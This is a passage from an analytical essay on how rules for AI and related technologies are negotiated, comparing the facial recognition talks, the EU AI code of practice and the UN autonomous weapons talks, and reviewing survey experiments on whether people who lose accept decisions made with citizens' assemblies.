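The trade associations may not have represented their members well. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar at Georgetown University, said that most leading companies already turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it, partly because of state laws. The associations were defending a less protective standard than their members already followed. This may be because an association has to keep its least willing member happy. If so, a convenor who invited individual companies might have got a better code than one who negotiated with their lobbyists.

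The privacy groups seem to have lost little by leaving. If they had stayed, they might have improved a few phrases, but they could not have forced a consent rule on anybody. Their departure made it harder to present the result as an agreement between both sides. Some of them could also go to court, where the ACLU won more from a single lawsuit than nine groups had won in 16 months of meetings. Illinois had required companies since 2008 to get written consent before collecting people's face scans, and it let individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. The ACLU sued Clearview AI, which had built a huge database of faces from online photographs, and in a 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop offering that database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States.

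### A code drafted by independent chairs

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves the details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office began work on the code in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from AI developers, other businesses, publishers, universities and civil society. The participants commented on each draft, but thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote and revised the text. Nobody else had a vote on the wording. The Commission and the member states then judged whether the finished code was adequate, and each company decided whether to sign it.

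One dispute was about which risks every signatory should have to assess. Developers wanted a short compulsory list, while civil-society groups wanted it to include large-scale discrimination, for example if thousands of employers screened job applicants with the same model and it systematically marked down people with foreign names.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Harmful manipulation |
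|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks | On the list of systemic risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Compulsory |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not on the compulsory list, but developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks | Compulsory |

Discrimination therefore lost its place in the third draft, and the final version restored a little of what that draft had removed. Civil-society groups objected to the third draft, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. Their best argument is that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. The developers' best argument is that the same definition covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most capable models, whereas a much weaker model can also discriminate against job applicants. Because the developers had a serious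 legal argument, the change is weaker evidence of capture than the loss of the red lines.

The procedure gave more cause for suspicion. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Most other participants joined large online meetings, where they could do little more than submit questions and vote for each other's. Developers have to carry out the code and know best what is feasible, so the Commission could defend consulting them separately about feasibility. That defence is weaker for the choice of which risks matter, because that choice is partly a question of values.

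Industry complained as well. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Complaints from both sides are poor evidence that a compromise is fair, since each side has a reason to complain whatever the text contains, if only to influence the next version.

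By the time the Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the full code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The major Chinese developers had not. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show this in some other way and can expect more questions. The AI Office undertook that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

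The code also bears on the dispute about political persuasion. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes using personalised targeting to distort the beliefs of large populations, so OpenAI must now assess the risk it cites to defend its own rule. But each company sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. A company could follow the code and still let its assistant write the letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities, if it had concluded that such letters posed no large-scale danger.

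### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN-backed Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Campaign groups may observe but have no say in the decision.

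In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told an expert group on autonomous weapons to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. The Netherlands, as chair, wrote a draft and revised it after each session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft, and a year later more than 70 did. During the review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. The main dissenters, Russia and the United States, were among the most powerful participants and have long argued that existing law is largely sufficient.

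The disagreements extended to single words. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, reports that in 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on describing the weapons as "lethal", a word that could exclude systems designed to damage equipment. By early 2026, some delegates were complaining that agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

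The largest cuts came on the last day of the expert group's final session, in September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and accounts from three people familiar with the meeting. After officials switched off the cameras and asked observers to leave, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. They removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack. They also removed references to ethical considerations and to explaining and tracing a system's decisions. The text still called for human control and judgement.

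The two countries each brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Tan (2026) adds that the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the remaining text was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. A decision on whether to begin those negotiations was due in November.

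Seven countries, led publicly by Brazil, then proposed opening negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to their proposal over the week.

| Stage of the November conference | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
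| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could define |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2:00 a.m. the proposal no longer contained a promise of a binding treaty, and Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. This account comes from Løvold, who isn't a neutral witness because he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. But the Associated Press report in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), gives the same outcome of two more years of talks and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty.

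The result has a date and a named task, which would normally distinguish a postponement from a stalemate. But the task no longer specifies whether the instrument would be binding, which was the disputed question. Delegates in the corridors said the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that is true, no argument made in the room could have won their agreement.

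Supporters of a treaty could still negotiate one without the countries that object. Governments banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, after the same convention had failed to. When the previous review conference also ended without agreement in 2021, Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners wanted a separate process, and Fortune (2021) that some saw the failure as their best opportunity in years. The states nevertheless spent the next five years in the same forum. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* points to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, although voting for consultations is much easier than voting for a ban.

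A separate treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they chose to join. Its supporters argue that the landmine ban discouraged even some countries that never joined it from using mines. But five European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian invasion, which suggests that a ban is fragile when a dangerous neighbour has not accepted it.

### The decision rule, the fallback and the weaker side's resources

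| Negotiation | Decision rule | If the participants didn't agree | Weaker side's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | General support for the whole text | No guidelines, and no new legal duties | Four ethicists among 52 members |
| US facial recognition talks | Consensus of those who stayed | Companies remained free to act, except under a few state laws | Nine non-profit groups, no veto |
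| EU code of practice | Independent chairs decided, and companies chose whether to sign | The Act applied anyway, and the Commission could write detailed rules itself | Less access to the chairs |
| UN weapons talks | Consensus of states | No new law | A large majority, many with small legal teams |

The code of practice produced the most detailed duties of the four, and it was the only case in which companies couldn't avoid regulation by blocking an agreement. That may be why its duties were more detailed, but the code also had independent drafters, a legal mandate and a different subject, and four cases are too few to separate these influences. The cases aren't a random sample either. All four are well known partly because somebody complained, and a negotiation that produced a good rule without complaints would attract less attention. Much of the evidence also comes from people who lost.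 We don't know what the texts would have looked like if the dissenters hadn't been invited, so we can't tell from these cases whether their participation improved the rules.

Comparing the same dispute under different conditions is more informative. In Illinois, companies that wanted to collect face scans had to get consent or risk a lawsuit. In Washington, D.C., many of the same companies faced no penalty if the talks failed, and their associations refused to accept a consent requirement even for identifying strangers on a street. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America, one of the groups that left the talks, blamed this lack of a penalty, writing in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) that companies had "no incentive" to agree to anything that might constrain their business. The comparison isn't perfect, because Illinois passed its law two years before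 Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in users' photographs. Legislators may have found it easier to regulate an industry that had hardly started.

Veto theory predicts the same pattern, since a participant who is happy with the fallback can refuse everything else. The European developers had less reason to stall over the code. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses instead tried to improve their fallback by asking the Commission to suspend parts of the Act for two years, but the duties for general-purpose models took effect on time. A credible fallback therefore needs a deadline that the participants can't easily move.

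A convenor who wants a serious negotiation should announce the fallback before it starts. OpenAI, for example, could invite campaign consultancies and civil-liberties groups to negotiate its persuasion rule, and commit to keeping the present ban if they fail to agree within six months. This would give the consultancies a reason to offer safeguards, but it would also let the ban's supporters win by doing nothing. If tailored messages became permissible after six months instead, the ban's supporters would be under pressure to compromise. No fallback is neutral, so the company would have to decide whether it would be worse to keep the ban wrongly or to lift it wrongly, and explain why.

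The decision rule shifts power but doesn't remove it. Because the European chairs wrote the code, no company could block a sentence the way Russia could in Geneva, but access to the chairs became more valuable. A public record of every meeting with them, with written reasons for each major change between drafts, would have let outsiders judge whether discrimination lost its place because of an argument or a private workshop. The expert group had neither independent drafters nor such a record, so the dispute about the red lines still depends heavily on a few members' recollections.

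Money and staff matter most when nobody has a veto, or when delegates revise a text too quickly for small teams to follow. Some of this is easy to fix. The chair in Geneva could have proposed giving delegations a full day to read the latest changes before adopting any text, and governments or foundations could pay for a shared legal team to advise the smaller ones. A company or regulator that invites non-profit groups to months of meetings could pay for their time, provided that it doesn't choose which of their staff attend. But better lawyers would not have saved the November proposal. Its supporters understood what Russia was removing, and they accepted each weaker version because they thought the alternative was no agreement.

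The same calculation determines whether a walkout is worthwhile. The privacy groups could leave the American talks without losing much, because the code would have been weak either way and they could continue their campaign in the courts and state legislatures. But the remaining participants didn't need their agreement to finish the code. The states that want a weapons treaty have a stronger option, since they can leave and write binding rules for themselves. They would have to decide whether a strict treaty without the main military powers is worth more than a seat in talks that those powers can block until at least 2028.

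## Survey experiments on whether the losing side accepts the rule

The privacy groups that left the American talks could continue their campaign in court. An ordinary user who dislikes an AI rule has fewer options, so it matters a lot whether that user accepts the rule as fair. Losers' consent is hard to study in real decisions because people tend to call a process fair when they like the result. Researchers usually avoid this problem by inventing a decision and choosing at random who made it and which side won. Respondents say what they want on the issue, then read about the decision and rate it.

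### Separating a fair process from a welcome result

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome*, analysed twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden, with 5,352 participants. Ten used invented decisions. In the other two, Swedish school classes decided whether to give real money to charity or spend it on a celebration. In one of the invented cases, 796 Dutch people watched a cartoon about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality and said whether they supported the plan. In some versions of the cartoon, 40 randomly chosen residents then spent a day discussing it, and the municipality did what most of them wanted. In the others, the mayor and councillors decided by themselves.

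The table shows how fair respondents thought the process was, in points out of 100, compared with people who lost when the council decided. The figures follow from the regression results in the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome*.

| | Respondent lost | Respondent won |
|---|---|---|
| Council decided | 0 | +13 |
| Citizens' forum decided | +9 | +22 |

The difference between the rows is the effect of the process, and the difference between the columns is the effect of getting one's way. Here the forum added 9 points for losers and winners alike. In a Swedish survey of 1,001 people, however, a participatory process added 20 points for losers but only 6 for winners.

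The bottom row shows that losers still rate the participatory process 13 points below winners, which a critic could take as evidence that participation fails. Werner and Marien reply that the proper comparison is with people who lose under ordinary representative government. By that standard, respondents rated the participatory process as fairer in all twelve experiments. The reply is sound, but the forum did not fully make up for losing, because those who lost after a forum still gave a lower rating than those who won without one.

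The balance depends on the issue. In another Dutch experiment, respondents chose between paying for more police officers and paying for social workers to help children with homework. The forum added 24 points and winning only 4, perhaps because people could live with either plan. (That experiment also worded the fairness question slightly differently.)

Only the three Dutch experiments involved a citizens' forum, and their design may overstate its benefit. All respondents first read that some residents wanted a forum. The comparison group then read that the municipality had decided not to hold one, so part of the difference between the groups could be due to annoyance at the refusal.

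### When the government ignores the advice

In the Dutch scenarios, the municipality always did what the forum wanted, but real governments often reject or dilute an assembly's proposals. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, therefore varied whether the final decision followed the recommendation. They asked 1,309 Irish adults about a basic income of €200 a week, funded by higher taxes and replacing most other benefits. The final decision was always the opposite of what the respondent wanted.

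A third of respondents read that no citizens' assembly had met. Another third read that an assembly had recommended the option they opposed and that the final decision had followed its advice. The rest read that an assembly had taken their side and been overruled. Within each group, half read that parliament had made the final decision and half that it had been made by referendum.

| Change, in points on a scale from 0 to 10 | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
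|---|---|---|
| Assembly met and its advice was followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly met and its advice was overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Without an assembly or a referendum, the average ratings were 4.76 for fairness and 5.58 for acceptance. An assembly made losing somewhat easier to accept if its advice was followed, but had no detectable effect on acceptance if it was overruled. A referendum helped more than either kind of assembly. It made no significant difference whether voters or politicians overturned the assembly's advice, although Germann and colleagues had expected people to mind less if voters did.

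Every respondent was on the losing side, so an assembly of ordinary citizens whose advice was followed had always disagreed with the respondent. People accepted defeat more readily in that case than when the assembly had agreed with them and been overruled. They may have resented seeing good advice ignored. They may also have found it easier to lose after hearing that well-informed fellow citizens had reached the opposite conclusion. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but persuasion doesn't account for the result, because respondents were equally likely to change their own opinion in every version of the experiment.

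Holding an assembly improved ratings of the process almost entirely among people with little trust in politicians. If distrust of AI companies works the same way, an assembly would reassure a company's critics most, provided the company followed its advice.

Ignoring an assembly can also do harm. *Mini publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* summarises research in which the gains in legitimacy disappeared, as in Ireland, or reversed, as in a Belgian experiment by van Dijk and Lefevere. In the Belgian scenario, 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two ways to spend an extra €10 million on transport, and the Flemish government adopted both, one or neither. A comparison group read that the government had decided after internal discussion. The 3,102 respondents answered on seven-point scales.

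| Compared with a government that decided alone | Fairness of the process | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Government adopted both recommendations | +0.64 | +0.45 |
| Government adopted neither | −0.64 | −0.53 |

Adopting only one of the two recommendations also seemed to lower support, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the measure. A government that adopts only the recommendations it likes may therefore end up with less support than one that never asked for any.

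The Irish and Belgian results may differ because of their comparison groups. All the Irish respondents read about citizens' assemblies before they learned whether one had met, so those told that none had may have felt they had missed out. The Belgian comparison group read nothing about citizens taking part. An AI company that writes its own rules and never mentions the public is closer to the government in the Belgian comparison group, so the risk of a backlash is relevant to it. OpenAI adopted some of the changes its survey participants wanted and refused others, much like the government that adopted one of two recommendations. But OpenAI also explained its refusals, and the Belgian experiment didn't test whether an explanation helps.

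A mini-public whose advice was followed raised perceived fairness by about a tenth of the scale in Ireland, in Belgium and in two of the three Dutch experiments. This is a modest gain, and the respondents had lost only a hypothetical vote. Soon after reading the scenario, 40% of the Irish sample couldn't correctly recall the final decision. The results were similar among those who remembered everything, but many people would read news about a chatbot's rules even less carefully.

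### How united should an assembly look?

In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) tested how the size of the majority in a citizens' forum affects people's support for it, which matters when an assembly decides whether to publish its disagreements or present a united front. They showed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland five pairs of imaginary forums and asked which of each pair they preferred. The forums varied randomly and independently in nine ways, including their size, their powers and whether about 52% or about 71% of members had backed the result, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

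The supplement to *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* gives the effects in percentage points.

| Feature of the forum | Change in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Clear majority (71%) instead of a narrow one (52%) | +6.2 |
| About 500 members instead of about 20 | +5.8 |
| Citizens discuss with politicians, officials and stakeholders | +5.7 |
| Result matches the respondent's own preference | +5.6 |
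| Considers all interests, even if this is inefficient | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Binding decision instead of advice to elected officials | −4.1 |

People cared whether the forum was united about as much as they cared whether it agreed with them. They did not seem to care whether it had considered everyone's interests. Organisers may therefore win more public support by smoothing over a forum's disagreements than by recording them, even if the resulting rule is vaguer.

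*Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) gives a similar warning, citing an American finding by Már and Gastil. People considered a mini-public less legitimate when they learned that it had heard advocates for and against a proposal. Some outsiders may take the mention of advocates as a sign of partisanship, even though hearing both sides is a basic part of good deliberation.

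Himmelroos and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,992 people in Finland, based on a real citizens' jury on climate policy. Respondents trusted the jury more if they read its recommendations and the reasons for them. Telling them that university researchers had helped to organise it, or that its members had questioned experts, made no difference to overall trust. But some information about the procedure increased trust among critics of ambitious climate policies, who had the most reason to expect that a jury commissioned by the environment ministry would go against them.

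A minority report makes disagreement more visible than a percentage does, so it might reduce the general public's support for an assembly. It also shows the losing side that somebody made their case, which might help them accept the result. Goldberg and colleagues' respondents were choosing between forums rather than reacting to a defeat, so their answers don't show which effect would be stronger among people who had lost. Researchers could test this by showing people on the losing side the same recommendation, passed by the same 71%, with and without the minority's reasons.

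### Hearing from the other side

People who lose may also want to know why others disagreed with them. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing other participants describe their experiences helps in *AI and Collective Decisions*. They recruited 181 people in the United States who had work experience. They independently varied whether participants first gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and their views on work, and whether participants could later explore a chart of other people, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted that they would support a proposal. This created four groups of 42 to 48 people.

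Everyone voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Participants with the chart had to open three profiles from different parts of the range of opinion and could listen to recordings of each person, which they did for about six minutes on average. Everyone then learned that each decision had gone against them.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the chart increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had decided by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, a less certain result (p = 0.06). Support for the policies themselves hardly changed. The chart therefore seems to have made people more willing to trust a decision they still disagreed with, which is close to losers' consent. One participant said a person's background explained their view, "but I still disagree".

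The chart did not consistently make people more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them. One participant feared that a conversation with an opponent wouldn't end well for either of them. A company that used such a tool might quiet opponents without prompting further discussion.

The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it weakened the chart's effect on trust. That effect was 0.53 lower among people who had been interviewed, leaving about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people reacted worse to losing because they felt more invested. The exact figures are uncertain, with about 45 people in each group. But if the pattern holds, dissenters who have put real effort into a process will be harder to reassure than people who only voted.

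### When AI runs the discussion

Tools like this could let far more people take part, but many people dislike the idea of AI in deliberation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas to match the adult population. Each respondent read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three to AI and three to humans.

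People were 0.15 standard deviations less interested in taking part when AI did the task, and they expected the deliberation to be 0.22 standard deviations worse. They were especially reluctant to let AI summarise, organise or combine people's arguments, which are the jobs researchers most want to give it, but they had no such objection to AI fact-checking.

People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no aversion to AI facilitation, while those who worried about AI's risks showed the most. AI facilitation would therefore be especially likely to drive dissenters away from a debate on AI rules.

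Experience may reduce the aversion. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and Fulay and colleagues' interviewees felt more heard after talking to an AI. However, those interviewees had already agreed to take part, and the study compared the AI interview with no interview, not with a human interviewer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people must decide whether to join before they have such experience. An organiser could let people choose a human facilitator and check whether more sceptics then accept the invitation.

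### Companies, experts, governments or citizens?

In all these scenarios, a public authority or voters made the final decision. A company usually makes the final decision about its own AI norms, and people may react differently to a decision-maker that they didn't elect and that profits from the result.

Goldberg and colleagues' respondents preferred forums that advised officials to forums that made binding decisions, and mixed groups to groups of citizens alone. These results don't suggest much support for letting a citizens' assembly set the rules for AI. But the description of the mixed groups put politicians, civil servants and stakeholders together, so we can't tell whether people would welcome a technology company's lobbyist.

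The design used in the refugee and basic income studies would work better for AI than asking people who should set the rules, because people may name whoever they expect to agree with them. Respondents would first say whether an AI assistant should write tailored political arguments for an adult who asks for them. They would then read that OpenAI, a regulator, an expert panel or a citizens' assembly had decided for or against their view. If respondents on the losing side accepted the same rule more readily from the assembly than from OpenAI, the difference would measure how much legitimacy the choice of decision-maker adds.

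### Acceptance without influence

The minimum-wage participants could not have changed the result, because Fulay and colleagues had fixed it in advance. They also chose the people on the chart to match that result, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. This was a reasonable way to study people who lose, but it means trust rose in a process where the votes had no influence and the balance of opinion was artificial.

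Some participants were suspicious. One wondered whether the vote percentages were real, but decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recorded voice. The recording was genuine, but it was not evidence that the votes had counted. A company could reassure people in the same way by showing them accurate quotes from their own comments next to a rule it had already decided on.

So a process that changes nothing can produce perceived legitimacy, at least briefly and among people who don't know it changed nothing. The effect is less likely to last once they find out. In the Belgian experiment, respondents who knew that the government had ignored the participating citizens rated the process as less fair than one without citizens. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found something similar in a game where another player divided $20 and always kept $17. People who could speak before the decision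 thought the other player was less fair than people who had no say did. Being ignored by someone who gains from ignoring you may be worse than not being asked, and an AI company that overrules the public in its own commercial interest would be in that player's position.

People may accept a rule because they overestimate their influence on it. Researchers can test for this by measuring acceptance before and after telling participants exactly what their participation changed. If acceptance drops sharply, it depended on the overestimate. The first survey alone can't show this, even if acceptance is high.

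The process also needs checking. Before a deliberation starts, a company could give an independent body a sealed copy of the rule it intends to adopt, along with the conditions under which it would change that rule. Afterwards, anyone could compare the sealed draft, the participants' recommendation and the final text. If participants objected to ten drafts and the company adopted all ten unchanged, a high approval rating would be poor evidence that they had any say. A single match between the draft and the final rule wouldn't prove that the company had ignored participants, because they may have agreed with the draft.
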